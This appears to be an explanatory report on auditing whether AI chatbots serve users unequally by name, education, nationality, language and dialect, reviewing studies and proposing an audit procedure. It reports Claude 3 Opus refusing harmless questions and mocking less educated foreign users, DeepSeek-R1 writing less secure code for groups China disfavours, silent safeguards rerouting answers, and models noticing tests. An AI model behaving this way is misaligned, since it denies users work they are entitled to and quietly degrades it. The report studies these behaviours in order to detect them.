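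Some product rules depend on who the user is. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for vetted organisations and planned to do so for selected biology researchers, so two biologists could ask the same question and get answers from different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ChatGPT applies stricter limits in some areas to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and the model can refuse more readily for users flagged as high-risk. These rules are deliberate, but an auditor has to record them because a gap between two accounts may come from their access level or predicted age rather than the prompt.

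Users may not always know that a safeguard has changed the answer. Fable 5's first system card described another safeguard, against using the model to develop competing frontier models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards* contrasts it with the visible switches to Opus. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary switch to an Opus model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the original safeguard's reach at 0.03 percent of queries and 0.1 percent of organisations, and argues that it would make many more people suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. An average this low can hide a large effect on a few users. If the affected organisations sent a typical number of queries, the safeguard would have affected about 30 percent of their queries, though large AI developers probably send far more, which would make the share smaller.

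*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that these safeguards also kept several outside organisations from evaluating the model fully, because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus. Professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering.

### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues had access to private ChatGPT conversations and the product's own memory mechanism, which outside auditors lack. They collected 1.1 million English prompts that paying users had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, kept only conversations whose users permitted such analysis, and removed personal information. They then generated new answers to the first message of each conversation as if the user had a different name. Thirty common American names represented men and women, and another 320 represented combinations of gender with four racial or ethnic groups.

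To limit how many private chats people had to read, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code, which covered about a third of all requests. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers, one generated for each group, and judged whether the difference would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which answer belonged to which group. In earlier trials where they did, it had called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups.

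As with the "ECE" request, random variation can look like stereotyping. If a chatbot suggests education and engineering projects equally often whatever the user's name, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

$$H=\Pr(\text{stereotype})-\Pr(\text{reversed stereotype})$$

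In the example, $H$ is zero. Across the tasks in the real data, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so chance does not explain most of what GPT-4o flagged.

The overall gender rate given earlier, below 0.1 percent, is this net rate. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, no model averaged above 1 percent on any task. The researchers also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The final versions showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias on selected tasks. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except in travel, where they were slightly higher.

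To check GPT-4o's judgements, 454 people made about 13,000 judgements of their own on answers to publicly available prompts.

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and White names | 0.75 |
| Black and White names | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and White names | 0.34 |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable, and the Hispanic results are much less so. The researchers chose pairs that covered the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings, which tends to raise a correlation. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, where most differences are slight.

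GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1 percent between genders and by at most 0.15 percent between racial groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With so many prompts, a large average gap in these ratings would almost certainly have shown up.

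This is good evidence that names made little difference to the average quality that GPT-4o could detect, but weaker evidence that they made little difference to correctness. GPT-4o had no answer key, so it could give a convincing mistake a high score, and the human raters did not check its quality scores. The test also covered only one model. It pooled all kinds of requests, so a 2 percent gap confined to 3 percent of chats would change the average by only 0.06 percent.

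A more detailed comparison found small differences in style. GPT-4o picked the answer to the female name as simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. It picked the answer to the male name as including more context in 51.4 percent. Missing context could make an answer less complete. However, GPT-4o seemed to detect differences that people did not, and Eloundou and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept.

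### What the laboratories test now

OpenAI still runs a version of the names test. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts in conversations where the user first gives a male or female name. GPT-4o rates the answers for harmful stereotypes but not for correctness. The researchers chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, then divided the resulting score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. That estimate is rough because a newer model may be biased on different prompts, and the tenfold ratio may not hold for every model.

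Anthropic's tests address different questions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether Claude treats opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. The Fable 5 system card also includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has right answers, but the identities belong to people mentioned in the questions, not to the person asking.

None of these three tests measures whether users with different stated identities get equally correct answers. An older test, described in the GPT-4o system card and cited in OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, came closer by checking whether the model performed differently for different speakers' voices. But a voice signals identity and also changes the input, so the model may misrecognize words spoken in an unfamiliar accent.

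OpenAI already has much of what it would need to test correctness. For GPT-5.5, it estimated the rate of disallowed content in conversations that resembled real traffic, with identifying details removed. It could take questions with known answers from such a collection and have the model answer each one under several stored identities.

### What conversation logs add, and why they mislead

Real conversations contain what people actually ask, in their own words, whereas much of the older research on bias used invented decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 prompts about such decisions with the same number of real chats and had software sort them into two groups by meaning. The groups matched the two kinds almost perfectly (99.7 percent), so results from decision-making prompts may not apply to ordinary chats.

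Logs also capture the effects of writing style and topic, which name-swapping misses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results for users with limited English suggest that these effects could matter. But in a log, users' identity is correlated with the topic, wording and difficulty of their questions. In this invented example, the model does slightly better for group B on both kinds of question.

| | Group A: share of questions | Group A: correct | Group B: share of questions | Group B: correct |
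|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 95% | 30% | 96% |
| Tax law | 20% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| All questions | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 72.2% |

In the log, group B gets far worse answers than group A, but only because B asks more about tax law. If both groups asked equal numbers of each kind of question, A would get correct answers 77.5 percent of the time and B 79.0 percent.

The subscription plan can cause the same confusion. If students mostly use the free version and lawyers mostly pay, their logs may come from different models. Eloundou and colleagues used only prompts from paying users, so their results may not represent what free users ask.

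Later messages are also hard to compare because they depend on earlier answers. A user who gets a poor first answer may ask a simpler question or give up. Comparing only conversations of equal length would then exclude some of the users the model served worst.

### Separating identity from the question

The auditor can replay a logged question under several identities without changing its wording, which keeps the topic and difficulty the same. Only the first message of a conversation is suitable, because the user's later messages might have been different if the first answer had been different. The auditor should also drop questions that reveal the original user's identity. Eloundou and colleagues filtered out the small share of prompts and responses that implied a gender or race.

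Replayed questions may also look less like a test to the model. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded. It found very few in simulated ChatGPT and internal coding traffic, and considerably more in some purpose-built tests. An unusual identity label in the user's message could make a replayed question look like a test again, so the auditor should convey identity through the product's memory feature if it has one.

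**Matching on task.** If the auditor can't rerun the product, the next best option is to compare similar questions from each group. For kinds of question $x$, with the same weights $w(x)$ for both groups, the adjusted gap is

$$\sum_x w(x)\,\big[q_A(x)-q_B(x)\big]$$

where $q$ is the share of correct answers. Equal weights in the example above give −1.5 points, a small advantage for B. Matching works only as well as the categories. "Tax law" covers both a student's first tax return and a company merger, and if the groups differ within that category, so will their results. It also requires enough questions of each kind from both groups.

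**Randomising people to assistants.** Researchers can randomly decide whether a participant's assistant knows their identity, though they can't randomly assign the identity itself. Participants from both identity groups receive the same problems, phrase their own questions, and use an assistant with or without stored facts about them. These results are invented.

| Correct answers | Assistant knows the user's identity | Assistant does not |
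|---|---|---|
| Group A | 82% | 80% |
| Group B | 74% | 77% |

The gap is 8 points when the assistant has the stored facts and 3 points when it doesn't. Storing the facts therefore adds 5 points, and the other 3 come from something else, such as how participants phrase their questions. A log would show only the combined gap. But the trial needs many participants to detect a gap of a few points, because people vary much more than repeated runs of one prompt.

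### A procedure for auditing a product

The main extra risk in a product audit is that the product changes while the audit is under way. Suppose an auditor asks all of A's questions in one week and all of B's in the next, and an update in between raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent for everyone. B will appear to get better answers by 4 points. In general,

$$\text{measured gap}=\Delta+(a_A-a_B)\,u$$

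where $\Delta$ is the true gap between A and B, $u$ is the change caused by the update, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the shares of each identity's questions that came after it. If the auditor alternates between identities throughout, the two shares are nearly equal and the error almost disappears.

1. Create several fresh accounts for each identity, on the same plan and with the same settings, region and declared age. With only one account each, the auditor can't separate identity from something peculiar to that account, such as a trial feature.

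2. Convey the identity the way a user would, for example by mentioning it in an earlier chat, then check what the product stored. Prepare accounts with placebo text and with no stated identity in the same way.

3. Ask each question in a new chat. Check the memory afterwards, because the test questions can themselves become memories. Delete any new entries, or use a fresh account for the next batch.

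4. Interleave the conditions. Ask the same question under every identity within a short period, and randomise the order each time.

5. Save the full answer with the date, time, app, plan, displayed model name, effort setting and any notice that another model answered. The displayed name may not identify the exact version, so include a few fixed questions with no stated identity every day. A sudden change in those answers may indicate an unannounced update.

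6. Count answers from a fallback model separately from refusals, but keep them in the main comparison. If identity did affect which requests the product switched, leaving those answers out would hide part of the gap.

7. Run a matching set of prompts through the API. A gap that appears only in the app probably comes from something the product adds, provided that the model versions match.

8. Repeat the audit over several weeks and report each week's gap as well as the average. Weekly gaps of 3.1, 2.4, −0.5 and 0.2 points average 1.3, which describes none of the weeks well. If the records show an update after the second week, the auditor should report the periods before and after it separately. Without such a record, splitting the data where the results seem to change risks mistaking chance for an update.

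## Evidence on education, language background and nationality

People can reveal that English is not their first language by saying so, by writing non-native English, or by asking in another language. An auditor should test these separately, because a model that does worse with broken English may have misinterpreted the question, whereas one that does worse after "I'm from Iran" may be responding to the user's nationality. The most detailed study of users' backgrounds, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, tested the effects of education, English proficiency and country of origin.

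### Biographies of more and less educated users

The researchers put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. A control condition had no biography. They ran the whole experiment four times.

Four of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies combine education with English proficiency. They describe Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston; Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?"; Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, who fishes and repairs old cars in a Russian village. The team adapted the first from Perez and colleagues' work on sandbagging, and GPT-4 wrote the others.

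On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for both less educated users. Llama's drop was significant only for Alexei, who was both less educated and a non-native speaker, and only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei. The paper gives these accuracies only in a chart.

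A further experiment isolated education. Within each pair of biographies, the hobbies and interests were identical and the phrasing was very similar.

| Accuracy (%) | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
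| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed with the user's stated identity. Claude scored 2.4 points lower on SciQ for the less educated American than for the more educated one, but 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. The interaction between education and country is therefore about 23 points. An audit that started from an educated American and varied one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of it.

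Llama's scores don't follow the user's stated education. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the more educated American's biography lowered it more than the less educated American's. On TruthfulQA, three of the four biographies significantly raised its score.

### Country of origin

To compare countries, the researchers took real biographies of PhD students from university websites, removed identifying details, and made versions for men and women from the United States, Iran and China. They also used GPT-4 and some manual editing to make counterparts describing less educated people. The table averages the SciQ results for men and women.

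| SciQ accuracy (%) | United States | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PhD student | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4, less educated | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, PhD student | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, less educated | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, PhD student | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, less educated | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

Among the PhD students, country made essentially no difference for GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-4 was near the ceiling on SciQ, but its scores for the three countries were also within two points of each other on TruthfulQA, where they had more room to vary. Claude did worse for Iranian PhD students on both benchmarks. For Chinese PhD students, it matched the control on SciQ and beat it by 3 to 4 points on TruthfulQA, so being foreign did not by itself lower its scores.

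Describing the user as having less schooling lowered SciQ accuracy for every country and model, by 2 to 3 points for GPT-4 and 14 to 17 for Llama. The drop varied substantially by country only for Claude.

### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent in the control condition. Neither trait raised refusals much by itself, with rates of 3.0 percent for less educated Americans and 3.8 percent for educated foreigners. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2 percent of questions from any group, and Llama at most 2 percent.

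The accuracy scores count refusals as failures, so they combine refusals with wrong answers. Claude scored about 11 points below the control, averaged over both benchmarks and the tables' five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users. By the earlier formula, about 6 of those points come from extra refusals and 5 from wrong answers. This split is approximate because the refusal rate also covers the Alexei biography, for which accuracy appears only in the chart.

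Some refusals concerned harmless questions. Claude declined to tell a less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, saying that the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users. It also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks.

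The researchers also read the replies for condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for educated users and for the other models. They describe this as an analysis of refusals, so the figure is probably a share of refusals rather than all replies. If the share was similar for foreign users, about one in twenty replies to them was a condescending refusal.

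Some examples in the longer version of the paper are correct answers, though. Claude correctly told Alexei that the diagram was a bar graph, but it used imitation broken English and ended a sentence with "da?" An accuracy score or a refusal count would not capture that.

### What else the biographies changed

Alexei's biography combines his schooling, nationality, English, interests and village life. It also says his English is poor and is itself written in poor English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of saying one is a non-native speaker from the effect of writing like one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that biographies written by a language model may be caricatures.

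His fishing and car repairs are also irrelevant to a science question, and Akpinar and colleagues found that off-topic descriptions alone can lower accuracy considerably. Claude's remark about ovulation and folk music is the kind of mismatch they described. The off-topic details can't be the whole explanation, because Claude still lost accuracy when the researchers kept the hobbies the same and changed only the education.

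In some replies, Claude seems to have confused its own role with the user's. Asked about the amniotic egg, it replied that "this ol' boy's expertise" lay in car repair and whittling, which are the interests of Jimmy, the user. The prompt may have encouraged this. It only told the model to choose an answer and left out the line "You are a helpful assistant", which had prevented such confusion in Vijjini and colleagues' checks.

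The biggest weakness is that each combination of education and English proficiency had only one biography, and the two for each country differed only in the name. Asking 1,000 questions gives a precise estimate for that biography but is weak evidence about other people with the same traits. Llama scored 67.4 percent on SciQ for one highly educated American and about 90 percent for another, a larger difference than most of those between groups. Claude scored 69.3 percent for one less educated Iranian and 80 percent for two others. The researchers report no systematic differences between real and generated biographies, but these results suggest that the particular text matters a great deal. The researchers did not include a placebo text to measure how much.

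The significance tests are a lesser concern. The researchers used a chi-square test, which ignores the pairing of the questions, so McNemar's test would usually have detected smaller gaps. Their test could also have exaggerated the evidence if they counted four runs of one question as four separate questions, and they do not explain how they combined the runs. They also do not report a correction for multiple tests, but a correction would not remove the overall pattern. The published tables by education and country contain 96 comparisons with the control. Chance alone would make about 10 of them significant at the paper's most lenient threshold, but 46 were, and 39 of those were drops.

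The three models date from early 2024, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested the same ones in the version they published in March 2026. Kondrup and colleagues tested newer models on health advice and included education and first language, but their results don't separate the effect of those details from the effect of a longer conversation. In Gupta and colleagues' study of code, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores for three nationalities differed by less than one point. Neither study repeats the biographies, so it is unclear whether newer models would treat somebody like Alexei as Claude 3 Opus did.

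### Stated identities and the trade-off with safety

Vijjini and colleagues used much plainer identity cues, such as "I am a Muslim" or "I am a senior citizen", which avoids the caricature. Their 31 main identities cover disability, religion, race, gender, politics, age and sexuality, but not education or language. They measured *utility*, meaning accuracy on ordinary tasks, and *safety*, meaning the share of harmful requests for which the model gave no harmful response.

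With GPT-3.5, stating an identity generally lowered accuracy on MMLU and raised safety. The two effects are probably related, since a model that becomes more cautious overall will also decline some harmless questions. In one example, a model responded to a Muslim user that a school mathematics problem about renovating and reselling a house promoted illegal activity, but it calculated the profit when no identity was stated. Increasing the number of traits stated for one user from two to ten gradually raised safety and lowered accuracy.

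Mixtral became less accurate with any stated identity, while GPT-4o became more accurate. Stating an identity could also make a model less safe. With a system prompt instructing it to tailor its responses to the user, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 62 percent for Hispanic users and 85 percent for Caucasian users.

The accuracy differences between identities were small. The standard deviation of MMLU accuracy across identities ranged from 1.1 to 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.5 to 2.0 for Mistral 7B, depending on which of seven system prompt wordings was used. The MMLU set had only 285 questions, so 1.5 points is about four questions. Some of that spread must be random variation between runs, which the personalization bias score does not subtract.

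For GPT-3.5, the researchers checked for noise. Three runs without an identity averaged 69.6 percent, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, and the scores for 12 of the 31 identities fell outside it. But the researchers ran each identity only once, at a temperature of 1.0, and single runs vary more than an average of three, so some of the 12 differences could be due to chance.

A supplementary test added 23 identities, including countries and occupations. The clearest differences were in safety, between occupations. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave less safe responses to users described as janitors than to those described as engineers. These results give little support to the idea that stating a nationality alone causes a large loss of accuracy.

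### Writing like a non-native speaker

Writing in non-native English may affect output quality more than saying that one is a non-native speaker. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tested the effect of non-native wording on MMLU. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7 percent of questions correctly in standard English, but only 68.8 percent when the wording imitated an Arabic speaker's English and 73.7 percent when it imitated a French speaker's. Scores for imitated German, Japanese, Mandarin and Portuguese speakers fell in between. Typos had a smaller effect, with the highest rate lowering the standard English score by about 5 points.

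These are large drops for a fairly recent model, but they may have occurred because the rewriting made some questions unanswerable. On average over the six language backgrounds, ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-3.2 and the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B each lost between 17 and 19 percent of their original score. A stronger model should normally be better at working out what somebody meant, and so lose less. We would expect such similar proportional losses if roughly a fifth of the questions had become unanswerable. Ruling this out would require people to answer the rewritten questions too.

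Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, investigated which features of non-native English matter. They took requests that people had made to chatbots in Chinese, such as to draft an email, edit a text or write a story, and had a language model translate each one into English at controlled levels of proficiency. One low-proficiency version includes the phrase "foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The dataset has 190,911 English prompts.

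The levels run from 1 to 4 on five features taken from a standard scheme for marking learners' essays.

| Feature | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas |
| Organization | Order and coherence |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence construction |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and capitalisation |

The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. One of the 34, Qwen3.8 27B, also rated the responses from 1 to 5. The researchers gave it a fluent translation of each request instead of the version the models had answered, so bad English in the prompt could not directly affect its scores.

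Raising one feature by one level was associated with response quality 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, with the largest effects for content and mechanics. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. The individual effects are small, but a learner is usually weak in several features at once. If the effects are linear and additive, going from the lowest level to the highest on all four features in the regression would add roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. The regression left out organization because it overlapped too much with the other features.

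The effect of content is difficult to interpret because, at level 1, the translating model was instructed to produce ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient, and a vague request is likely to get a less useful answer in any language. The effect of mechanics is better evidence of a penalty for language itself, since missing capitals and misspellings rarely change what someone is asking for. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the development of ideas. This conclusion fits their finding that models seldom copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses but did copy weak organization and vocabulary. It fits the quality ratings less well, because mechanics affected them more than vocabulary did.

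Another comparison used three models and pairs of prompts with similar meanings. Prompts with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better responses, but organization made almost no difference, and prompts with better grammar tended to get slightly worse responses. These relationships also varied by task. In fiction, for instance, prompts with a richer vocabulary tended to get lower-quality responses.

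Several of the measurements are rough. In a check of 100 responses, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings. People rated 100 of the translations 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so some information was lost. The prompts are machine imitations of learners' English, all based on Chinese. No users took part, although the study's subtitle mentions "end user performance". The study measures first responses, which a real user might improve by asking again.

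### Dialect and reasoning accuracy

Models can also be less accurate for native speakers who write in other varieties of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in several dialects and found lower accuracy on average. Accuracy fell most for Singaporean English and African American English, by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU.

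Those figures cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, which inflates them. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the dialect. Among the questions it got right in standard English, it will get only 80 percent right in the other dialect, an apparent 20-point loss even though dialect had no effect. Real models are more consistent than this, so part of the loss is probably real, and accuracy was also lower on the full set of questions. A fair control would reword the questions within standard English and count how many right answers became wrong.

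*Lost in the Request* (2026) examined software agents that search for and act on a user's emails. Dialect lowered performance on all three benchmarks. The loss remained even when the agent had found the right email, so poor searching does not fully explain it. The model with the highest baseline score changed significantly in the most conditions, so choosing a stronger model did not solve the problem. However, the rewriting into dialect used every documented feature wherever it could. Few people speak that way all the time, and the paper calls this a deliberate worst case.

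### Asking in another language

Users can avoid writing in non-native English by prompting in their own language, and this need not lower quality. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5, all now old models, on 460 programming tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Native speakers corrected every translation. Code from English prompts was not consistently the most correct. Chinese prompts did better for Python on one benchmark, though this advantage did not fully carry over to larger tasks, and no language was consistently best for Java. Hindi prompts tended to produce riskier code.

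The language of a question can also change which facts a user learns. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. In Russian, 85 percent of answers about the radio mentioned Alexander Popov, compared with 48 percent in the other languages. Bi Sheng appeared in 98 percent of Chinese answers about printing and 79 percent of those in other languages. Famous English-speaking inventors such as Alexander Graham Bell almost always appeared, whatever the language. After adjustment for answer length and several other factors, the odds that an answer named a claimant were 1.8 times as high in the language associated with that claimant.

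The results suggest a gap in completeness, because an English speaker is less likely to be told that Popov has a claim. They do not show a gap in correctness, since these disputes have no agreed right answer.

Guey and colleagues never told the models the user's nationality, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues stated it but asked every question in English. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens when a user writes in English that she is Russian. An auditor could separate the effects of language and stated nationality by asking about the radio in four ways.

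| | Question in English | Question in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| No stated nationality | Baseline | Effect of language |
| "I am Russian" | Effect of nationality | Both together |

Models answered in the language of the question 99.2 percent of the time, so the auditor should also hold the language of the answer constant. Otherwise, a difference in quality could come from the model writing in Russian rather than from it reading a question in Russian.

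### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that training text contains little writing in some dialects, which may make questions in those dialects harder for models to process. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* offers some support. It measured *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and had the largest loss of accuracy. But heavier rewriting would raise perplexity and could also damage the question, so this correlation does not establish the cause.

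The amount of available text does not fully explain Guey and colleagues' results either. They measured it roughly, by the length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Adjusting for it reduced the odds ratio for language only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.50.

Training text may also contain prejudice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent, competent and trustworthy. Claude's mock dialect resembles such stereotypes, but nobody has traced the model's wrong answers to particular training text.

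Another explanation, also suggested for sandbagging, is that poorly informed raters reward agreeable but mistaken answers during preference training, when a model learns from human ratings. This would create a gap between users only if the model also learned to give such answers mainly to people who seem uneducated, rather than to everyone.

This explanation predicts the largest gaps on questions about popular misconceptions. GPT-4 and Llama 3 partly fit the prediction. Their accuracy dropped significantly for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions written to exploit a model's weaknesses, but not on the other TruthfulQA questions. Claude did not show this pattern, and its largest drops were on SciQ's science questions, where misconceptions should matter less.

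The explanation also predicts that preference training increases the gap. Vijjini and colleagues tested three models at different stages of training and found the opposite. The spread in accuracy between identities grew during instruction tuning, when a model learns to follow requests, from 1.13 to 1.25 points in one case and from 1.54 to 2.21 in another. Preference training then reduced it slightly. In a separate experiment, they did their own preference training on a version of Mistral 7B. The combined variation in safety and accuracy fell from 3.60 to 3.27, or to 3.17 when the training prompts included random user identities. These changes are small and may partly be noise. The tests also did not vary education or the raters' expertise, so they are stronger evidence against the general idea than against Perez and colleagues' version of it.

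Preference training could instead teach a model to withhold answers to avoid misleading people. Claude sometimes gave this reason, telling a less educated user that it did not want to guess and "possibly mislead you". A model's stated reason is weak evidence of the real one, but this explanation is consistent with a model refusing to answer a user's question when it can answer it.

A model might also infer that the user has little ability and adjust its answer. Claude's comments about what users from small villages would know support this explanation for the biographies. It is less convincing for dialect, because in *DialectLLM* (2026) even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify which variety of English a user was writing. The paper argues that a model that cannot identify the variety cannot reliably understand the request, but people often understand accents they cannot place. If models lose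 accuracy on dialects they cannot name, difficulty with the wording is a more likely cause than a judgement about the speaker. A model could still form an impression of someone's education without identifying their dialect.

An auditor could test these explanations by sending the model the same fluent question with different descriptions of the user's education. A difference in answer quality would suggest that the stated identity has an effect. The auditor could also send the same non-native wording with the user described as a professor, and poor answers would suggest that the wording is responsible.

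### Comparing the effect sizes

| What changed | Source | Model and measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education, American user | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | −2.4 points |
| Less education, American user | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4, SciQ | +0.8 points |
| Less education, Iranian user | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | −25.5 points |
| Less education, Iranian user | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4, SciQ | −0.6 points |
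| Iranian instead of American PhD student | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | −3.0 points |
| Iranian instead of American PhD student | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4, SciQ | +0.4 points |
| One of 31 stated identities | Vijjini and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, MMLU | Standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0 points |
| Non-native wording | *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* | ChatGPT-5.2, MMLU | −12.0 to −16.9 points |
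| Singaporean or African American English | *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* | Several models, MMLU questions answered correctly in standard English | −7 to −20 points |
| One level higher on one feature of written English | Zhou and colleagues | 34 open models, quality from 1 to 5 | +0.04 to +0.14 points |
| Russian instead of another language | Guey and colleagues | 11 models, share of answers naming Popov | +37 points |

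Stating the user's education or nationality changed accuracy by a few points at most in GPT-4 and Claude, except when Claude was told that the user was a less educated foreigner. Rewording the question in non-native English or dialect lowered accuracy far more, and did so in a model nearly two years newer. These larger drops are also the most likely to be partly due to rewording that damaged the question, so the true effect of writing in non-native English or dialect could be much smaller. Claude's 25.5-point drop for less educated foreigners was measured with the question unchanged, but it rests on a single pair of biographies. With the biographies used to compare countries, the corresponding drop for Iranians was about 12 points.

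## Evidence on political context and affiliation

The best-known claim that political context lowers the quality of a model's work comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025, so the model is nearly two years old.

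### What CrowdStrike tested

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They kept each task the same and changed the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most versions then named a client or setting, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model attempted every task five times under each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

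These cues describe the organisation that will use the code, and the user reveals nothing about themselves. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* blurs this distinction by saying the code was worse "when programmers identify as linked to Falun Gong", which nobody in the experiment did. The result therefore applies most directly to people who use a coding assistant whose system prompt names their organisation.

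A judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The table combines CrowdStrike's figures with earlier ones from the Washington Post, which Slashdot quotes.

| Client in the system prompt | Answers with security flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

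R1 also refused 45 percent of requests said to be for Falun Gong and 61 percent of those said to be for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike ran the raw, openly available model, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain these refusals.

The increase in R1's flaw rate from 19 to 27.2 percent is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". R1 was about as secure as its competitors when no client was named. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a flaw rate of 16 percent for a Western open model. CrowdStrike did not publish Western models' flaw rates with Tibet in the prompt, so its report does not show whether this increase is specific to DeepSeek.

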